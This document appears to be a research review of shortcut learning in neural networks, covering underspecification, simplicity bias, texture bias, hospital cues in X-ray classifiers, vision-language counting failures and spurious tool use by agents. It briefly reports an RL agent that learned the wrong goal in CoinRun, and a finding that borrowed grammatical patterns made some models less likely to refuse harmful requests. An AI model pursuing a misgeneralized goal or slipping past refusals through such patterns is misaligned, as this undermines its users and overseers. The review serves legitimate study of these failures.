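In *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Mollema (2024) thinks that both Watson and Sterkenburg went too far. Sterkenburg's demand for an ideal method is misplaced, because imperfect clustering can still help scientists approximate natural kinds. Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so loose that almost any mental process could make the claim true. Mollema also doubts that everyday words follow natural kinds closely and, much like Putnam with Lake Michigan, points to the loose everyday use of "water".

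George's results support Sterkenburg's objection about the choice of rule. In a collection of celebrity photographs, men made up 6 percent of the blond faces. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the internal numbers of a network trained to recognise blond hair, the best cluster for blond men was only about 14 percent blond men. When they clustered the same photographs using numbers from a network pretrained on a huge general collection of images, the figure rose to 93 percent, although the cluster captured fewer of the blond men. On the other datasets George did better without the general-purpose network, so no single choice made in advance would have been right for all of them.

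Watson's test of stability is useful but not sufficient. Every run of George on the skin photographs produced a cluster of benign lesions without colored patches, so the cluster is stable. But a patch in the photograph doesn't make a lesion a different kind of lesion.

### The limit set by the input

Like the lakes of H₂O and XYZ, two stones that give identical pixels get the same label from any classifier, and clustering can't separate them either. Suppose the photographs of polished jadeite and polished nephrite are indistinguishable as a group, so that $P(x \mid \text{nephrite}) = P(x \mid \text{jadeite})$ for every photograph $x$. Bayes' rule then gives

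$$P(\text{nephrite} \mid x) = P(\text{nephrite})$$

The photograph does not help tell jadeite from nephrite. If 90 percent of the stones are jadeite, a network of any size can do no better than to answer "jadeite" every time, which gets every piece of nephrite wrong.

Real photographs are usually more informative, since a good one may show the difference in lustre. Weighing the stone is more reliable, as it was for the Guangzhou pebbles. Specific gravity is about 2.95 for nephrite and between 3.24 and 3.43 for jadeite, so a 100-gram piece of nephrite weighs about 66 grams when hung in water, while a typical 100-gram piece of jadeite weighs about 70. The refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light, also separates them. It is about 1.61 to 1.63 for nephrite and about 1.65 to 1.69 for jadeite.

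If density is an input, a rule as simple as "jadeite if above 3.17" can separate the two minerals, which no network could do from identical photographs. A plot of the stones' densities would show two groups with a gap between them, even to someone who didn't know there were two minerals. When a photograph is not enough to identify a skin lesion, doctors can get past the same limit with a biopsy, which lets a pathologist examine the tissue itself. About half of the benign lesions without a patch in Sohoni and colleagues' collection had needed one.

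## Why does training so often settle on the surface cue?

No classifier can separate two stones that give identical pixels, but in most surface-cue failures the image does contain the feature that matters. The animal's shape is visible in every photograph of a cow, so a network could learn it, but training often produces a network that relies on the grass. This happens partly because a rule based on grass also fits the training data. When several rules fit equally well, how people build and train the network determines which one it learns.

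### Many rules with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. In the cow example, a classifier that ignores the grass does as well as one that uses it. They contrast this with a structural failure, where the most accurate rule for the training data uses the surface cue. One such failure involved a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse.

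A structural failure should recur in every training run, whereas an underspecified procedure may give different results from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which fixes chance details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test pictures they were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

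Language models varied in a similar way. The researchers trained 100 versions of the model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all matched human judgments about equally well. But they differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested classes. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a picture has a white pixel. The next contains only the rules that fit the training data, and the one inside it contains those that also pass a held-out test. The smallest class contains the rules that still work when conditions change. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail when conditions change.

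When the training data fit more than one cue, a network's architecture can determine which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weight, to tell stars from moons, and it learned position instead of shape. Such a network can easily use position by adding up the brightness in the two corners where stars appear and subtracting the brightness in the other two. To recognise a shape, it would have to compare neighbouring pixels, and learn to do so separately for each part of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

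Underspecification explains why training can settle on a surface cue, but not why this happens so often. If training chose at random among the rules that fit the data, it would settle on shape fairly often.

### How often a cue is right and how easy it is to use

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They built artificial data in which they could change one without the other. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two underlying numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a surface feature $z_s$, whose signs tend to match the label. The predictivity of feature $i$ is

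$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The model doesn't receive the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_c z_c w_c + \alpha_s z_s w_s$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are random directions and the factors $\alpha$ set how strongly each feature shows up. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the surface feature more available without making it right more often.

The core feature predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time. Because it was sometimes wrong, even the best possible classifier would give the surface feature some weight, so Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. When both features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the more available one. With the surface feature amplified enough, the network relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks showed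 more bias. Linear models, which only take a weighted sum of their inputs, were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias.

In pictures, a larger cue can be more available. The researchers trained a smaller image network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features. When the circle had four times the square's pixel area, the network favored the circle's color even when it was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than animals do, which may be one reason networks use the grass. On pictures of land birds and water birds, networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it or turned the background grey.

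Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the direction of the bias in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If $a_i$ is the availability of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ is a quantity that rises with its predictivity, the direction is

$$\mathrm{sign}\big[(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)\big]$$

A positive sign in the formula means that the network is biased towards the more available feature. When the two features are equally predictive, this happens whenever their availabilities differ. The bias can favour the less available feature only if that feature is sufficiently more predictive. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, and it approximates part of the calculation, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

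### Simple rules and how many networks compute them

Hermann and colleagues chose which cue to amplify, whereas Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made several natural cues equally predictive and looked at which one the network used. Their training pictures showed simple figures that varied in color, shape, size and orientation. The four cues always changed together, so every figure of the first color, for example, also had the first shape, size and orientation. Any one cue was enough to get every label right. The researchers then tested the network on mixed figures, such as one with the first color and the second shape, where the label it gave showed which cue it was using.

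Three very different architectures relied far more on color than on any other cue, and did so from different random starting points. Two used color almost exclusively, while the third also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. On photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' answers, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labeled.

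In these results, the rule a network learns does not look random. To explain the pattern, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest version of one network that could learn to label the pictures by it. Color needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The third architecture favored the cues in the same order. But the researchers measured complexity with a version of that architecture, so the result partly restates that a network favors cues it can learn easily.

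Their further argument is that simple rules are more abundant, in the sense that more settings of a network's weights compute them. Earlier theoretical work had found that the probability $p(f)$ of getting a function $f$ from randomly chosen weights obeys, roughly,

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants with $a > 0$. The inequality is an upper limit, so it shows that complex functions are rare, not that every simple one is common. Scimeca and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by taking networks that used a particular cue, disturbing their weights and training them again. Networks that had used color returned to color even after large disturbances. Those that had used another cue drifted towards color as the disturbance grew.

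Researchers call this tendency towards simple functions simplicity bias, and often credit it with the success of neural networks on new data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) concludes that this bias works very well on average but suits some real tasks poorly. It also depends on design choices, especially the activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit), so a different design could favor different cues.

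More data can sometimes overcome the bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the labels into the shortest possible message. The message has two parts, a description of the rule $h$ and whatever else is needed to recover the labels $D$ once the rule is known:

$$L(h) + L(D \mid h)$$

Suppose describing the shape rule takes 10,000 bits more than describing the ground rule, and the shape rule is always right while the ground rule is right for 95 percent of pictures. Correcting the ground rule's errors then takes about 0.29 bits per picture, so the shape rule gives the shorter message after about 35,000 pictures. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, the ground rule needs no corrections, and its message stays shorter however many pictures there are. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved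 from simple to complex features along the path their theory predicts, though on a partly synthetic benchmark.

### What the network learns first

A second line of explanation concerns speed. When a network takes a training step on one picture, its outputs for other pictures change too. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, records these side effects. For each pair of inputs, it gives the strength with which a small step on one moves the output for the other:

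$$K(x, x') = \nabla_{\omega} f(x) \cdot \nabla_{\omega} f(x')$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the network's weights, and the gradient $\nabla_{\omega} f(x)$ is the direction in which changing them raises the output for $x$ fastest. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across all the inputs that training can adjust without disturbing the other such patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which sets how fast the network learns it. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error in pattern $i$ after time $t$ is

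$$e_i(t) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\, e_i(0)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, its error has shrunk to about a thousandth by the time the slower one's has halved.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters, such as cows on grass, camels on sand and a few cows on sand. The features of the biggest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. That would hardly matter if the other features caught up, but in general they don't. When the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the trained network gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

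$$\frac{\pi_k m}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $\sigma^2$ is the average spread within clusters. With $m$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to 1, a cluster with 45 percent of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5 percent gets 0.05. If the clusters had no spread at all, both weights would be 1.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labelings matched the top patterns of a ResNet-18. On the bird pictures, the labeling based on the shortcut matched better than the true one, but under the usual training loss the gap averaged 0.015 and varied by 0.045 across five runs. They had also built the shortcut labeling by inspecting the network's own predictions.

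LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. Their inputs are lists of $+1$s and $-1$s. The label is $+1$ if the first two entries differ and $-1$ if they match, so neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry is a surface cue that equals the label in nearly every example. The network learns the third entry first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples barely change its weights, and its progress on the true rule stalls. As the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where the cue is right and zero where it is wrong. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the cue were absent.

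The proof holds only if exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule while retaining the surface cue.

### An example with two features

A small calculation shows how a linear model can rely on the wrong feature even though the right one is perfect. Suppose each input has two numbers, a core feature equal to $y \times 1$ and a surface feature equal to $y \times 5$. Both always give the label in training, but the surface feature is five times as large. The model's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its sign is the predicted label. To classify every example with a margin of at least 1, the weights must satisfy

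$$y(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2) = w_1 + 5w_2 \ge 1$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights do so. The core feature alone would work with weights $(1, 0)$, and the surface feature alone with $(0, 1/5)$. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is

$$(w_1, w_2) = \left(\tfrac{1}{26}, \tfrac{5}{26}\right)$$

The core feature then contributes $1/26$ to the margin and the surface feature $5 \times 5/26 = 25/26$. If the surface feature reverses in new data, the margin becomes $1/26 - 25/26 = -24/26$, and the model gets every example wrong.

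Ordinary training leads to these proportions because each step moves the weights in the direction $(1, 5)$, which is $y$ times the input for every example. A model that starts with zero weights therefore always gives the surface feature five times the weight of the core feature. More generally, when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient training with logistic loss tends towards the direction of the smallest weights that achieve the margin.

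In this tiny example, reversing the surface feature for a single training example would change the solution. The weights would also have to satisfy $w_1 - 5w_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest pair would be $(1, 0)$, which ignores the surface feature. With real inputs, a model can fit such exceptions in other ways. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with a perfect core feature, a surface feature ten times as large that was right 90 percent of the time, and 298 numbers of pure noise. The model got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40 percent on data where the surface feature was right only 10 percent of the time. It had used the surface feature for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise.

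Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are relatively unbiased, which doesn't contradict this result because their setup was different. The classes in their experiments overlap, so no linear model can separate them, and they trained with squared error, which then has a single best solution in terms of the two features. Making the surface feature five times as large makes its best weight one-fifth as large, so its contribution to the score stays the same. In the two-feature example, many solutions fit perfectly, and the preference for small weights favors those that rely more on the larger feature.

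Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, and this theorem assumes tightly clustered data, which makes it much closer to the two-feature example. For features of sizes 1 and 5, the theorem's kernel has one relevant eigenfunction, $(x_1 + 5x_2)/26$, which is exactly the solution above. The theorem measures bias by whether the normalised output pattern changes when a feature is rescaled in a particular way. Only one pattern is available, so it can't change, and the measured bias is zero even though the surface feature supplies $25/26$ of the score.

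Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the pursuit of large margins. Lim and colleagues reply that this is not the only cause, because their networks also relied on shortcuts when trained with squared error, which doesn't seek large margins. The two groups disagree partly because they use different data. In Puli and colleagues' example, the core feature equals the label exactly, so training with squared error would pick out that feature alone if there were more examples than weights. Lim and colleagues use scattered clusters in which no feature matches the label exactly, and the size of each cluster influences the result.

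### Whether scale and pretraining change the preference

Larger models still learn accidental correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that the Tülu 3 language models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same examples, all picked up quirks of those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but size made no large difference. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), stronger spurious correlations made models worse at recalling facts and less likely to decline questions about unknown people. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

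Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. In one test in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades without seeing any solved examples. As Claude Opus 4 and some other models reasoned for longer, their predictions got worse, and they could shift their attention from hours of study to less relevant facts such as sleep and stress. Qwen3-32B's predictions improved. The language models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the effects of size and reasoning length than about the strongest models of late 2026.

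Pretraining has a clearer effect, because it changes which features are available when training on the new task begins. D'Amour and colleagues found that pretraining does not remove underspecification. Even when they pretrained 30 copies of a large network on 300 million images, the copies still varied far more on some distorted pictures than on ordinary ones. But pretraining can change which cue a network relies on. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Standard networks mostly went by texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that large vision-language models still often used spurious cues. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with kinds of cue the models had not seen, but it somewhat reduced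 their overall performance.

In one case, Lim and colleagues found that pretraining reversed the preference. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which 95 percent of the cats were dark and 95 percent of the dogs were light. A network that started from random weights relied mostly on color, whereas one pretrained on ImageNet relied mostly on the animal. ImageNet contains labeled dogs and cats, so the pretrained network already had the features it needed. ImageNet also contains many birds, but its labels don't divide them into land birds and water birds. On that task, the pretrained network's answers still matched the shortcut labels slightly better than the true ones, at about 83 percent versus 82.

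## Which trained models have been found to rely on surface cues?

Many of the examples so far came from data that researchers built to encourage models to rely on a surface cue. Models trained for ordinary purposes, from X-ray readers to commercial chatbots, fail in similar ways, though it isn't always clear which cue causes the failure.

### Texture and shape

The best-known result on images is from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used software that redraws one picture in the style of another, for example to give a cat the skin of an elephant. They then had people and convolutional networks (CNNs) classify the pictures. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 percent matched the shape for people, compared with about 22 percent for a standard ResNet-50. When the researchers retrained the network on pictures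 with randomly swapped styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share rose to about 81 percent.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this test. The borrowed textures also carried color and pieces of outline, so a picture textured with chairs might contain recognisable bits of chair. The texture covered a larger area than the shape because it filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

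Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while mostly keeping edges, and removed color by turning the pictures grey. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

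| Percentage of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the columns are hard to compare. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about 52 percent of a picture's texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18 percent of its shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape could lose more from the shuffling than from the smoothing.

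Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks saw the same pictures. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 percent of its accuracy and people lost about 2 percent. This supports part of the 2019 finding, that the network depends on texture more than people do, even if texture isn't its main cue. CLIP almost matches people in every column.

The same architecture also relied on different features in different fields. ResNet-50s trained on satellite pictures depended much more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and those trained on medical images depended more on color. Texture may be a good way to tell farmland from housing, so these differences aren't necessarily faults.

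### X-rays and where they came from

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token. The study used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Anyone who could tell which hospital an X-ray came from could therefore make a good guess about pneumonia without looking at the lungs. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

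A network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was right for more than 99.9 percent of images. Another network, trained to detect pneumonia on images from two of the systems, had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out images from those two, but only 0.82 on images from the third, in Indiana.

A drop in the network's score at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or equipment. Zech and colleagues therefore resampled the training data to change how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the two training hospitals. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on test images from those hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as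 a cue.

Detectors of COVID-19 in X-rays are a more extreme case. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined the kind of detector that many groups published early in the pandemic. These detectors were often trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. Networks trained this way had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Text markers near the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders were among the features that influenced their answers.

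### Sentence patterns and meaning

Language models had a similar problem with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models output "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it. In MNLI, a standard training set, about 2,400 examples had this complete overlap, and "yes" was correct for 89 percent of them.

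McCoy and colleagues built a test, HANS, in which relying on word overlap gives the right answer only half the time. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored about 84 percent on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS it was nearly always right when the answer was "yes" and usually wrong when it was "no". Adding HANS-like examples to its training data greatly improved its accuracy on HANS. In a 2020 follow-up, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT that all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI. On sentences that swapped subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. This is another example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

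*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models for a related tendency to associate grammatical patterns with subject areas. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with a similar grammatical pattern.

To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own grammatical pattern, and the wording was kept vague ("has an association with") so that it would not reveal the subject area. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94 percent of pairs correctly in the usual pattern but only 40 percent when the same pairs appeared in another area's pattern. The smaller models' accuracy dropped by 51 and 41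 points.

Replacing key words with their antonyms should have changed the answer, but the largest model still gave the original one 93 percent of the time. Replacing them with random words of the right grammatical type reduced this to 13 percent. In this experiment, the pattern could override a changed meaning, but it usually didn't produce the original answer when the sentence was meaningless. The Paris example is more striking than the typical result.

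Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them, using instructions from a public training collection. When classifying posts as positive or negative with slightly reworded instructions, GPT-4o was 69 percent accurate for familiar patterns and 36 percent accurate for unfamiliar ones. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such gap. The researchers also found that borrowing a pattern from an unrelated task could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

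The evidence from released models is weaker than that from the fine-tuning experiment. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which patterns GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording and unfamiliar if it didn't. But an instruction that has already failed is likely to fail again when a word or two is replaced with synonyms, so some gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar patterns would appear even if the model had never linked patterns with subjects. They also did not test reasoning models.

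### Counting the legs on a five-legged animal

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have learned a lot about what pictures usually contain, and this knowledge can act as a surface cue. An animal that looks like a puma almost certainly has four legs, so a model can usually give the right number of legs without counting.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong. They added a leg to a bird or mammal, a stripe to the Adidas logo, or a row to a chessboard. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers were the ones correct for the unaltered versions. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was about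 2 percent.

The 17 percent average slightly overstates how well the models did, because one of the seven topics, optical illusions, had yes-or-no questions. The models got about half of those right, as they would have by guessing. They averaged about 11 percent on the six counting topics.

Vo and colleagues tested whether a small open model failed to detect the extra leg by training a simple classifier on the output of its vision component. The classifier told four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95 percent accuracy, while the complete model was right half the time and almost always answered "four". The vision component's output therefore contained the information, but the part of the model that produced the answer did not use it. This was a single small model, so the explanation may not hold for the larger ones. The evidence for those is indirect and comes from a different experiment,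 in which removing the background or other familiar context from the pictures raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent.

Memorised facts can't explain every error. The researchers also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. No model could have learned these grids from the internet, yet more than half of the wrong answers about the exceptional cell gave the number that would have fit the pattern.

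Other objects in a scene can also mislead models. *SpurLens* (2025) describes an automated search for such cues, which compares how models perform on an object with and without a possible cue present. It reports that modern vision-language models are still highly susceptible to these cues.

The counting problem persists in models released in 2026. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (*CounterCount*, 2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting would be easy. People answered 98.9 percent of questions about the normal pictures correctly and 97.5 percent about the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6 percent on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. In about three-quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models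 gave the usual number.

High accuracy on normal pictures did not ensure high accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on normal pictures, at 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on the altered ones, compared with 64.6 percent for the open model Gemma 4 31B. Models also made this kind of mistake more often when something was missing than when something was added. When a picture showed fewer parts than usual, such as a four-legged animal with only three legs, they gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time.

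Alzahrani and colleagues tried several remedies, but each raised accuracy by only a few points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts raised average accuracy to 53.8 percent. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same average effect. Longer reasoning added 3.8 points for the four open models they tried it on. They ran the main test with reasoning switched off and without the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

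### Agents that learn the wrong reason to act

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions by rewarding it when it succeeds. The reward can leave the goal ambiguous, just as labels can leave a category ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

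When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

Language-model agents can make a similar mistake when they choose tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for a Python program. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions: a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction about how to format the answer.

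They then gave the agent math problems with and without the cue, and measured the difference in how often it searched the web:

$$\Delta_{\text{search}} = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem},\ \text{cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem})$$

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the web-index tag raised the search rate from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. The formatting instruction had its largest effect on harder problems, where it raised the rate from 1.7 to 23.4 percent.

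A test of final answers could easily miss the agent's reliance on the web-index tag. With the tag, the agent searched on 40 percent of the school problems and got 83.0 percent right, compared with 84.4 percent without the tag. It could search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so rewarding correct answers did little to discourage searching.

The reverse experiment had almost no effect. When Yang and colleagues added programming cues to the math problems, the agent did not start writing many unnecessary programs for factual questions. They attribute this to how well the agent had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while accuracy on math barely changed. If they are right, an agent may become more prone to shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. But the experiment compared only two tools, which differ in many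 other ways. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached to factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points.

Yang and colleagues also varied the percentage of training examples with the formatting instruction that were factual questions. At 80 percent, the instruction still raised the search rate on the harder math problems by 11.7 points. At 70 percent it had no effect, and at 60 and 50 percent the effect was about 1 to 2 points. This looks like a threshold, but the results come from one cue and one training run at each level, and the threshold could easily be different for another cue.

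Their fix was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. During training, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and judged whether each tool call was necessary. The total reward was

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,k$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of calls judged unnecessary. With this reward, none of the three cues raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on math generally held up or improved.

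The fix works because the judge assesses whether a problem needed a search, which the original reward left out. It therefore depends on the judge assessing this correctly. The results for the repaired agent cover only math problems, on which it almost never searched, with or without a cue. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have nearly the same search rates, so the fix also needs to be tested on questions that require a search.

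### What the cases share, and where larger models do better

In most of these cases, the cue gave the right answer for all or nearly all of the relevant training examples. The share of exceptions needed to stop a model from relying on the cue seems to vary a lot. Exceptions in 2 percent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, whereas exceptions in 11 percent of the overlapping sentences in MNLI did not stop BERT from relying on overlap. In the tool-use experiment, 20 percent was too few, but 30 percent was enough.

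Newer and larger models have improved, but unevenly. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 31 percent accuracy on their altered pictures, compared with 20 percent for the best of the original five models. Much of the gain came from counting chess pieces, where it reached 85 percent. It was right only 5 percent of the time on animals with an extra leg. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger versions did better on altered pictures in most of the open model families they tested, but worse in the Gemma 3 family.

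Training a model to look at the right thing can help more than making it larger. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters, can answer a counting question by marking the position of each object and counting the marks. It answered 74 percent of the questions about extra legs correctly. Some larger models can inspect a picture more closely but often don't. o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures but used them for only 30 percent of Vo and colleagues' questions. It answered 52 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 25 percent overall.

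## How can one tell which cue a model is using?

As with the cows and camels, one can't tell which cue a model is using from its accuracy on a held-out sample from the same source. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used microscope images of healthy tissue and of breast cancer metastases from two hospitals whose images differ slightly in tint. They picked 1,000 images so that 98 percent of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98 percent of the cancer from the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on 800 of these, and it classified 99.0 percent of the remaining 200 correctly. On a test set with equal numbers for every combination of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55.3 percent overall and 9.2 percent on the worst combination.

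A rule that used only the tint would have been right on 196 of the 200 held-out images, so only the other four could distinguish it from a perfect rule.

### Setting cues against each other

Those four images are informative because the tint suggests one label and the tissue another. One can test for a suspected cue by collecting or making more images like them. With two classes and a cue that is present or absent, the images fall into four groups. If a model ignores the cue, its accuracy hardly depends on whether the cue is present. If it follows only the cue, it is right on nearly all the images where the cue and label go together as usual and wrong on nearly all the others.

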